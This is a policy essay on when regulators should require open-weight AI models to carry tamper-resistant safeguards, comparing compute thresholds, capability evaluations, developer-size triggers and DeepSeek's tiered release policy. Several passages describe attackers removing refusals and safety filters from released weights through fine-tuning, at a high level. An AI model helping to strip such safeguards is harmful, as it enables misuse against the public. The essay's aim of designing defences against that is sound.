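Many benchmarks that developers report have almost nothing to do with the dangers regulators care about. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They first checked the model against 597 questions labelled by experts.

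One count of evaluation questions included 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and 31 on offensive hacking. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. More than 100,000 related to whether a model makes things up, though most of these were ordinary factual questions that a model could simply get wrong.

The percentages are less reliable than the counts. More than half of the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700 MMLU questions, but the exam itself has about 14,000, and most of those counted appear to be practice questions distributed with it. They also left out the specialised tests that companies and outside evaluators run, often confidentially, and chose benchmarks partly because companies commonly cite them.

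*Bench-2-CoP* shows that a trigger cannot rest on the scores already in a typical model announcement, not that nobody tests for biological or cyber risks. A regulator would have to name specialised tests and ensure that someone maintains them. For protein and DNA models, suitable tests are largely missing.

### What the tests cost

METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million. Creating a good biology benchmark costs a comparable amount, with estimates of $0.4 million for a virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a broader set of questions about laboratory research. But a finished benchmark is cheap to run on the next model. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 431 people per group would cost almost $11 million, though somewhat less if much of the original cost was fixed.

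These sums are minor for the largest companies, but they can exceed what a smaller developer spends on the model itself. A training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so one trial the size of Hong and colleagues' would cost nearly three times as much as the training.

Time is the other constraint. The trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a smaller pilot study, estimates that ethical review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release.

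METR proposes running trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and relying on benchmarks in between. Companies could pool the cost, or government institutes could pay. Adding another model to a trial is straightforward once participants are in the laboratory. However, the proposal depends on tightening safeguards when a later trial finds a problem, so METR limits it to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

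Regulators could partly get around this by testing closed models first. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, so a standing team could run an eight-week trial on a closed model and have the result before an open-weight model of similar ability was ready. If the closed model gave dangerous uplift, the regulator would know roughly which test scores to worry about. The open-weight model could still have different strengths, and the regulator would have less warning if the lag shrank.

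#### Proportionality in EU law

European regulators can demand the most thorough test available only if it meets the principle of proportionality, which requires that a measure suit its aim, that no gentler measure would work as well, and that its burden not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to model testing in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the EU's AI Office, though they write in a personal capacity.

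On one account, a suitable evaluation reflects real conditions, can detect meaningful changes in performance, tests something relevant to the risk, and meets ordinary scientific standards. A saturated benchmark would be poor at detecting changes in performance. An evaluation is necessary if no cheaper one gives as much information. To strike a balance, a regulator would start with cheap tests and require more expensive ones if the results are inconclusive, too high to tell models apart, or worrying.

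In software hacking, for example, HonestCyberEval shows a model code with planted flaws and asks it to find and exploit them. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up. CyberGym covers many more vulnerabilities and appears to be the most expensive of the three. A regulator might require only HonestCyberEval unless there are signs of higher risk.

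Giving expensive tests only to models that pass an easy one is a sensible way to protect small developers whose models are weak, but it does less for a small developer with a strong model. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators should weigh the burden against the provider's size and capacity. They also take the release strategy into account, and list open-source availability among the early signs of risk that can guide the choice of test. On that reasoning, a regulator could demand more evidence from a small company that publishes its weights than from a similar company that keeps them private. They also ask how far a constraint is self-inflicted, so a regulator would probably give little weight to a developer's complaint that the tests take too long if the developer had already announced a launch date.

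No court has ruled on how this applies to AI evaluations. Mougan and colleagues themselves say researchers still lack good methods for comparing how informative different tests are, which makes any specific requirement open to challenge.

### Who does the testing

The European Commission has the strongest legal position. It can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts, but the AI Act does not require developers to wait for the results before publishing a model. The Commission's AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work. That year the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help assessing risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, enough for roughly five laboratory trials at the price of the one Hong and colleagues ran.

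Britain's AI Security Institute has no power to compel developers, so it tests the models they agree to share. Its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, until recently called CAISI), is much smaller. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

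If a government body uses an evaluation trigger to decide whether a company may publish a model, the company will want to see the reasons, and so will anyone who suspects the decision was political. A testing centre that publishes nothing cannot satisfy them.

Private auditors could supply some of the missing capacity. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. They also aim to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls described so far are mainly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They address what a model does while a company is running it, so an auditor could approve them without trying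 to fine-tune the weights.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe how they use outside evaluators and to disclose in their release reports how much those evaluators were involved. It does not require them to hire any, and most open-weight models fall below its compute threshold. Auditing would help a tamper-resistance rule only if lawmakers also specified which attacks the auditor must try.

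### The American review of frontier models

The United States has come close to an evaluation trigger on paper. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that the order also calls for a process to identify which models count as "frontier".

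On 4 August, officials told companies in a closed meeting that US testing would not cover open-weight models from Chinese developers, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* (The Straits Times). *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that open-weight models from American companies were exempt too, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) described a similar exemption. Nine days after the meeting, the White House was preparing to bring powerful open-weight models back into the programme, according to *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (PYMNTS, 2026).

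On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the government had not published the framework. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not say which models it covered.

The original exemption had a political rationale. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, though his company sells closed models and competes with the Chinese developers. From the standpoint of durability, the exemption is backwards, because the case for testing before release is strongest when the developer cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

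Bringing open weights back in would help only a little, because a voluntary review cannot stop a release and developers cannot plan around criteria they have not seen. The 30-day window is also only about half as long as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

### Developers abroad and altered copies

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, with developers increasingly building on Alibaba's Qwen or DeepSeek. An American rule that covered only American developers would miss most of these models. It might also do harm if it pushed honest users towards foreign models without durable safeguards. The EU's rule formally applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, but a person in Europe can download the same model from a server elsewhere.

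Export controls offer limited help. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that they work only at the right chokepoints. The Manhattan Institute instead proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection for cooperating on security, in return for regularly publishing capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. This would create an evaluation trigger without a mandate, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to take part. Z.AI's work on the framework by Tse and colleagues suggests that at least some of them take the problem seriously. A domestic rule can make safer models available, but it would not remove unsafe models released by the others.

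Modified copies pose a similar problem domestically. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently in several countries, which makes it hard to say who is responsible for a harm. Much of the damage so far has come from such copies. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

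No regulator could evaluate every copy of a popular model, so regulators have to rely on the original developer's test for all of them. Hosting sites could take down copies whose uploaders advertise that they have removed the safeguards, which would make such models harder for casual users to find but would not stop someone from making one privately.

The test also has to happen before release to be useful for a durability rule. Independent researchers can examine an open model more closely than any closed one, and Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's R1 made such work possible on a model near the frontier. But if researchers find after release that the safeguards are easy to remove, a regulator can use the result only to set a stricter rule for the next model.

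Open-weight developers have one reason to cooperate earlier. A developer about to publish its weights loses little by giving them to a trusted evaluator a few weeks ahead, whereas a closed developer would be sharing its most valuable secret. Thinking Machines, for example, allowed outside tests of Inkling before its release. Thirty days is too short for a trial with human participants but enough for serious tampering tests, since the heaviest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took less than a day.

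## Can the two triggers be combined, and when must they fire?

Pretraining data filtering, the safeguard that has withstood the most tampering so far, must be done before training, when a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but has no model to test. Even a tampering test that takes less than a day therefore comes too late. A compute trigger can fire in time but often selects the wrong models, while an evaluation trigger is more accurate but fires late. Most proposals for combining them use compute or another easily measured indicator to choose which models to test, and the test results to decide what the developer must do. The proposals differ mainly in how they treat dangerous models trained with little compute.

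### What a developer can do after a failed test

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, intending to publish the weights, and tests then show that the model would be dangerous after tampering. The developer can add safeguards in post-training, but attackers usually undo such safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. It can filter its data and train again, which takes months and costs about $28 million at $7 million per 10^25 FLOP, or it can keep the weights private and perhaps sell access through its own servers. A regulator whose trigger fires this late can in practice only block the release or accept a weak safeguard.

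A late trigger can still influence earlier decisions if developers expect it. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the training compute, so filtering this model's data would cost at most about $280,000 in computing. If that were the only cost, filtering would be worthwhile whenever the developer saw more than a 1% chance of having to retrain the model. If filtering also lost it $2.5 million in sales by weakening the model's biology knowledge, the break-even chance would rise to about 10%. A developer can judge these odds only if it knows beforehand which tests it will face and what counts as failing. An evaluation trigger with published criteria could therefore encourage filtering, but the American review could not, because, as Conner points out, outsiders do not know which models it covers.

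The developer also needs to know before training that it will publish the weights. A company that trains a model for its own service and decides a year later to release the weights had no reason to filter the training data.

### Warnings before and during training

The earliest warning would be the notice that Erben and colleagues propose a developer give when it commits resources to pretraining. They add that regulators need to clarify how certain a developer must be of crossing the threshold. Notification alone does not change the training data, but a durability rule could require the developer to either filter the data then and later show that the filter's effects survive tampering, or leave the data alone and accept that permission to publish will depend on a test of the finished model.

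Before training, a developer also knows whether it will use biological sequences and whether it will distil from a stronger model. A rule requiring developers to report either plan could reach small genomic models and distilled models in time. The rule would depend on honest reporting, which is unlikely from a developer that collects a rival's outputs through fraudulent accounts.

#### Tests on unfinished models

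Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. A developer that finds a problem in a checkpoint a quarter of the way through a $28 million run would probably have to start again, losing $7 million, because filtering only the remaining data would leave whatever the model had already learned.

Tests of a checkpoint understate the finished model's capability. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, quadrupling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 4 ≈ 0.23 units, or about five months of progress at the frontier. The warning level for a checkpoint at a quarter of the run's compute should therefore be at least 0.23 units below the finished model's. Even this margin may be too small, since the scale compares finished models and the checkpoint has had no post-training.

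#### Forecasts from smaller models

A developer can also train a few small models first and extrapolate. Training pilot models with a tenth, a hundredth and a thousandth of the planned compute would add about 11% to the total. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced. It asks them to forecast how much training compute would take a model over its thresholds, and to share the forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

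Such forecasts could be fairly accurate for general ability. Across the Llama families, the gain from ten times the compute stayed within about 0.1 units of its average. If the training recipe stays the same, a forecast for a model trained with ten times the compute might therefore be off by about 0.1 units, or roughly two months of frontier progress.

Specific abilities are harder to forecast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and that performance rose well above chance only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted no arithmetic ability. All-or-nothing scoring may explain some of these jumps, but the article argues that such scoring is often appropriate because a mathematical answer is either correct or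 not. It is often appropriate for laboratory procedures too, since one wrong step can ruin the result. A forecast can therefore support a claim that a model will be too weak in general to be dangerous, but it is poor evidence that a strong model will lack a particular skill.

#### Tests of closed models as a warning

Trials on closed models can reveal a danger in time to filter an open-weight model's training data only if the results arrive before its developer starts training. The Manhattan Institute cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. An eight-week trial on the closed model would take two of those months. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster of 2,000 processors would take about two more, before any post-training. With a four-month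 lag, the open-weight developer would already be training when the results arrived.

### Compute as a filter, evaluations to decide

Heim and Koessler would use compute only to find models that deserve a closer look, and they say regulators should not choose mitigations based on compute alone. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. Under this approach, a developer whose model crossed 10^25 FLOP would have to test it, and only a bad result would lead to a durability requirement.

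The practical argument for a filter is that it reduces the burden on small companies. Transformer argues that dropping compute thresholds and testing every new model directly would kill many startups and require thousands of evaluations of models that obviously pose no risk. Trials with people can cost more than a smaller developer spends on training, which supports the concern about startups. Transformer adds that other possible filters, such as the number of users, track performance less well and often become known only after release.

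But the argument shows only that regulators need an easily applied first stage, which could also be an ordinary benchmark. It also relies on a threshold that rises slowly, so that only a handful of the largest companies have to comply. Transformer explicitly leaves aside whether thresholds should fall to catch the later, smaller models that a durability requirement also has to cover.

For open weights, the second stage has to include worst-case fine-tuning like OpenAI's on gpt-oss. UK AISI notes that testing a model only through its inputs and outputs cannot reveal the risks from modifying it, so evaluators need full access.

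A regulator could use several compute thresholds instead of one. The article from the Institute for Law and AI describes an American proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which would have required registration and benchmarks for models trained with less compute, and a safety plan and a permit for models trained with more. For open-weight models, a regulator could require cheap benchmarks above 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP and notification before training above 10^25 FLOP. By the article's count, more than 200 models were above 10^23 FLOP, which is few enough for cheap benchmarks but too many for human trials.

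### Reaching dangerous models below the threshold

Evaluations that apply only to models above a compute threshold cannot catch a model below it. Several designs are meant to cover such models in other ways.

#### An equivalence clause

Versions of California's vetoed SB 1047 covered models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities, according to Transformer, which calls the similarity clause "a bit of a fudge". The clause would cover a distilled model that matches a much larger one. But a developer below the threshold cannot tell from the clause alone whether its model counts as similar. A benchmark score with a named reference model, as in the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues, would make the clause predictable.

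The clause also needs a date. "Similar to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2024" describes a fixed level of ability, which a durability rule needs. Without the date, the reference becomes more capable each year as methods improve, and the rule stops covering models it once covered.

A rule that joins the two triggers with "or" covers a very different set of models from one that joins them with "and". Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls for mandatory review of frontier models "as defined by training volume and capability". If a model has to meet both criteria, the capability test can only exempt models above the compute threshold, and the rule doesn't cover any dangerous model below it.

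#### A presumption the developer can rebut

Under a presumption, a model counts as covered until its developer proves otherwise. To be exempt from a tamper-resistance requirement, the developer should have to prove that the model stays harmless after tampering. The AI Act requires proof only that the model is not among the most capable.

Under a presumption, a model also stays covered when the evidence is unclear, as it was in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

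A developer who rebuts the presumption before training can offer only forecasts, and if the finished model is stronger than forecast, it is too late to filter its training data. A regulator could accept an early rebuttal provisionally, so that the developer carries the risk of a bad forecast. That should make developers more cautious about claiming that a model will be weak.

#### Cheap benchmarks before costly tests

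METR's template puts benchmarks in the first stage. A model counts as "pre-frontier" if it meets three conditions:

- It scores below a set of general benchmarks chosen to lie under the best models of early 2024.
- It scores well below those models and human experts on cheap tests of biology, hacking and AI research.
- Its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If a model fails any of these, the developer must run full evaluations. The template leaves the cut-off scores blank but lists reference points. On BioLP-Bench, which tests the ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures, the average expert scores 38.4%, OpenAI's o1 33% and GPT-4o 20%. A cautious developer might therefore set the cut-off somewhat under 20%.

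The third condition covers protein and DNA models, which general benchmarks miss because those tests cannot be run on them. Developers also know before training whether they will use such data, so this condition can give them time to filter it.

In the second stage, the developer looks for tasks that any dangerous model should be able to do, and tries to show that its own model cannot do them. It has to try as hard to get the model to do these tasks as a malicious actor with the weights might, including by fine-tuning. The developer repeats the process for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it tested, and at least every six months.

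The template has two problems when applied to open-weight models. First, its reference scores are old. DeepSeek-V3 had already beaten GPT-4o on most general benchmarks by the end of 2024, so nearly every serious new model would now go straight to the costly stage. The regulator would have to raise the cut-offs, ideally to the scores of the weakest model that evaluators have found dangerous. Second, for chemical and biological weapons, the template accepts refusals and filters as safeguards if they are robust enough to prevent meaningful help to malicious actors. These can work for a hosted model, but an attacker who has the weights can remove both.

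DeepSeek has since adopted a scheme of its own that also begins with cheap comparisons. As IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes it, the company's December 2026 policy sorts models into three levels:

- L1 models are weaker than the strongest open-weight model, and DeepSeek may publish them.
- L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the global frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close they come to its red lines, apply strict mitigations and approve the release explicitly. Before publishing the weights it must also test the model without its guardrails and consider a staged release.
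- L3 models match or beat the global frontier. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless it can document a sufficient safety margin.

DeepSeek's AI risk management policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (Yicai Global, 2026). *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that a committee of at least seven people from DeepSeek's own management and staff oversees the policy.

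Using levels avoids expensive tests on weaker models and puts the strictest conditions on the strongest. But a model's level depends on what others have released. If DeepSeek publishes an L2 model that becomes the strongest open-weight model, its next model of nearly the same ability falls into L1 and does not have to be tested without guardrails. The level also depends on the finished model's results, which come too late for filtering training data unless DeepSeek predicts the level in advance.

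#### Capability and safety benchmarks together

High capability does not always mean high risk, and a model below the frontier can still be dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, therefore proposes two triggers side by side, one for general capability and one for results on safety benchmarks. To limit costs, evaluators would apply the most rigorous safety tests only to models that exceed a capability threshold or are intended for high-risk fields.

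Safety benchmarks often measure whether a model will help with something harmful, not only whether it can. AILuminate, from the industry group MLCommons, tests how well models resist prompts designed to draw out dangerous answers. To measure what an open-weight model can do, evaluators would have to remove its refusals before running the benchmark. Vanschoren warns that language models wrote many safety tests, which can make the tests unreliable.

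The route for high-risk fields is more useful here because it could cover a model with modest general ability and strong biology capabilities. But a rule based on the model's intended field depends on the developer's plans, while the danger comes from whoever tampers with the model.

### Triggers based on the developer

A law can also cover companies instead of individual models. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a proposal to base triggers on a developer's size or spending. California's SB 53 already adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would apply its full licensing scheme only above very high revenue and AI-spending thresholds, according to *AI #179 Part 2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill.

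A company knows its size before it starts training, so a trigger based on company size fires in time for filtering the training data. It exempts startups without requiring anyone to count FLOP. It would also cover a large company that trains a teacher model, keeps it private and publishes only a distilled student, because the rule would apply to everything the company releases.

For open weights, though, a trigger based on developer size misses the developers who benefit most from others' work. A small company can distil a strong model for a fraction of its cost, and a university can publish a genomic model with no revenue. The size trigger makes more sense as an addition. It could require large developers to give notice of every model they intend to publish, while a test of the model itself covers everyone else.

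### Evaluation as the price of a benefit

The Manhattan Institute's October 2026 scheme offers companies antitrust protection in exchange for releasing open-weight models on a predictable schedule. It has no compute filter and relies on independent risk evaluations alone. Gupta, Fuller and Speer, who wrote the scheme, acknowledge that the models must be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and they call the range that meets all three conditions narrow.

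The schedule has an advantage for durability that the proposal does not emphasise. A laboratory that knows it must publish a model next year can filter the training data now, but it no longer has that chance if it opens an older model that it trained for its own service. However, a laboratory that has promised a release and wants to keep its antitrust protection will want the model to pass, so the evaluator's independence and a published pass mark would matter even more than under an ordinary rule.

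### Four invented models

The table compares four rules on four hypothetical open-weight models. A model counts as dangerous if an attacker with a fixed budget could bring it above the harm limit.

- The filtered general model, at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, has high general ability. Its filter survives the attack, so it is harmless.
- The distilled general model, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, also has high general ability and is dangerous.
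- The genomic model, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, cannot take general benchmarks and is dangerous.
- The weak general model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from an inefficient developer and is harmless.

Developers give notice when they plan a training run that will reach the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The capability evaluation is costly but accurate, and it includes fine-tuning the model on the material that the developer filtered out of the training data.

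| Rule | Filtered general | Distilled general | Genomic | Weak general | Costly evaluations | Was filtering still possible when the trigger fired? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | False alarm | Miss | Miss | False alarm | 0 | Yes, for the two it caught |
| Evaluation of every model | Cleared | Caught | Caught | Cleared | 4 | No |
| Compute, then evaluation | Cleared | Miss | Miss | Cleared | 2 | Yes, for the two above the threshold |
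| Compute or benchmark score, then evaluation | Cleared | Caught | Miss | Cleared | 3 | Yes for the two above the threshold, no for the distilled model |

Adding evaluations to the compute rule removes both false alarms but neither miss. Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, an expensive evaluation as 0.5, and a miss as 100. The total loss is then 202 with compute alone and 201 with compute followed by evaluation. It falls to 101.5 if a benchmark score can also trigger the evaluation, and to 2 if every model is evaluated.

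That last figure is misleadingly low, because real regulators face far more than four models. If we add 1,000 small, harmless general models that fall below both the compute threshold and the benchmark cut-off, the total for evaluating every model rises to 502 units, more than twice the total for compute alone. This illustrates the startup argument. The combined rule's total is still 101.5, plus a small amount for running cheap benchmarks. If METR's condition on biological data also applies, the rule catches the genomic model and the total falls to 2. These results assume that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. If the two were equally bad, the total would be 4 for compute alone and still 2 for the combined rule with the biological condition.

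Compute looks better as a trigger on timing than on costs. The rules with an early trigger give useful notice to the developers of the two harmless models, but none to the developer of the dangerous distilled model. After a benchmark flags that model, its developer can only retrain, rely on a weaker safeguard or withhold the weights. A duty to report planned distillation and biological data would give notice to the developers of both dangerous models, so they could filter their training data too.

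Combining the triggers also depends on the quality of the evaluation. If tampering could undo the effect of the filter, the filtered model would be dangerous, and the compute threshold alone would correctly flag it. But an evaluator who left the filtered documents out of the attack would clear the model, so adding the evaluation as a second stage would cause a dangerous model to be missed.

### The case against any durability trigger

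Some critics would object to every rule in the table. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that the hard obstacles to weapons of mass destruction are laboratory skill, materials and screening, rather than text. Closed models can give much of the same written help, and foreign open models will remain available whatever American law requires.

If this is right, durable safeguards prevent little harm, and no trigger can make the requirement worthwhile. But the point about laboratories holds better for novices than for trained biologists, and developers of closed models can still ban users. Foreign availability is the most serious objection, because one equally capable model without safeguards is enough to make the rule ineffective. DeepSeek's policy makes it a little less certain that Chinese developers will always publish their strongest models,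 but the policy is voluntary and the company judges its own compliance.

Critics also warn that restrictions would push development offshore. The industry letter of July 2026, which AI Central's *Cui Bono* says grew from 25 signatories to more than 270 companies within two weeks, makes this argument and adds that restrictions would concentrate ability in a few providers. An opinion column in the Washington Examiner argues that countries wanting their own AI would build on Chinese models, and that Americans should not need federal permission to publish weights. *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke*, another Examiner column, would keep open weights exempt from federal review but wants the government to publish which kinds of capability concern it. It would also encourage developers to publish evaluations that others can repeat, and digital fingerprints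 of their models so that everyone can confirm they are testing the same file. These measures would be useful under any trigger and place little burden on developers.

Commercial interests complicate the debate on both sides. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, thinks many safety concerns are sincere but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper rivals. The companies behind the open-weights letter gain when more customers run models on their own hardware. These interests are little evidence of whether a durability trigger would work.

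Others would rather wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long term, but would wait for this to become clear instead of spending political effort on a ban now. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar position in 2024, recommending that open models be evaluated and monitored but that their release not be restricted (Venzke 2024, *NTIA's Balanced Approach*). Waiting does little harm while open-weight models are not dangerous. But filtering has to begin months before release, so a government that waits for the first dangerous model will have no durable safeguard for that model, and perhaps none for others already in training.

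The Straits Times reports that Cairncross, the national cyber director, objects to regulation in general, arguing that it would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a fair complaint about numbers fixed in a statute, but a law could set the level of harm and let an agency update the benchmarks and compute figures, as the AI Act allows the Commission to do by delegated act.

The most difficult objection is that a durability trigger that includes hacking would in practice ban the strongest open-weight coding models, unless developers can separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. The ban would include the kind of model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its servers. Filtering has worked best for precise scientific knowledge, while hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Thinking Machines is researching whether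 the two can be separated. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

That is a reason to confine a durability trigger to biology and chemistry for now, but not to exempt open weights from all duties. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. Mowshowitz adds that no law can both deal with catastrophic risks and let anyone publish any open model under all circumstances. For hacking, the available measures are mostly staging releases to give defenders time to repair their software, and not publishing a model when that time would not be enough.
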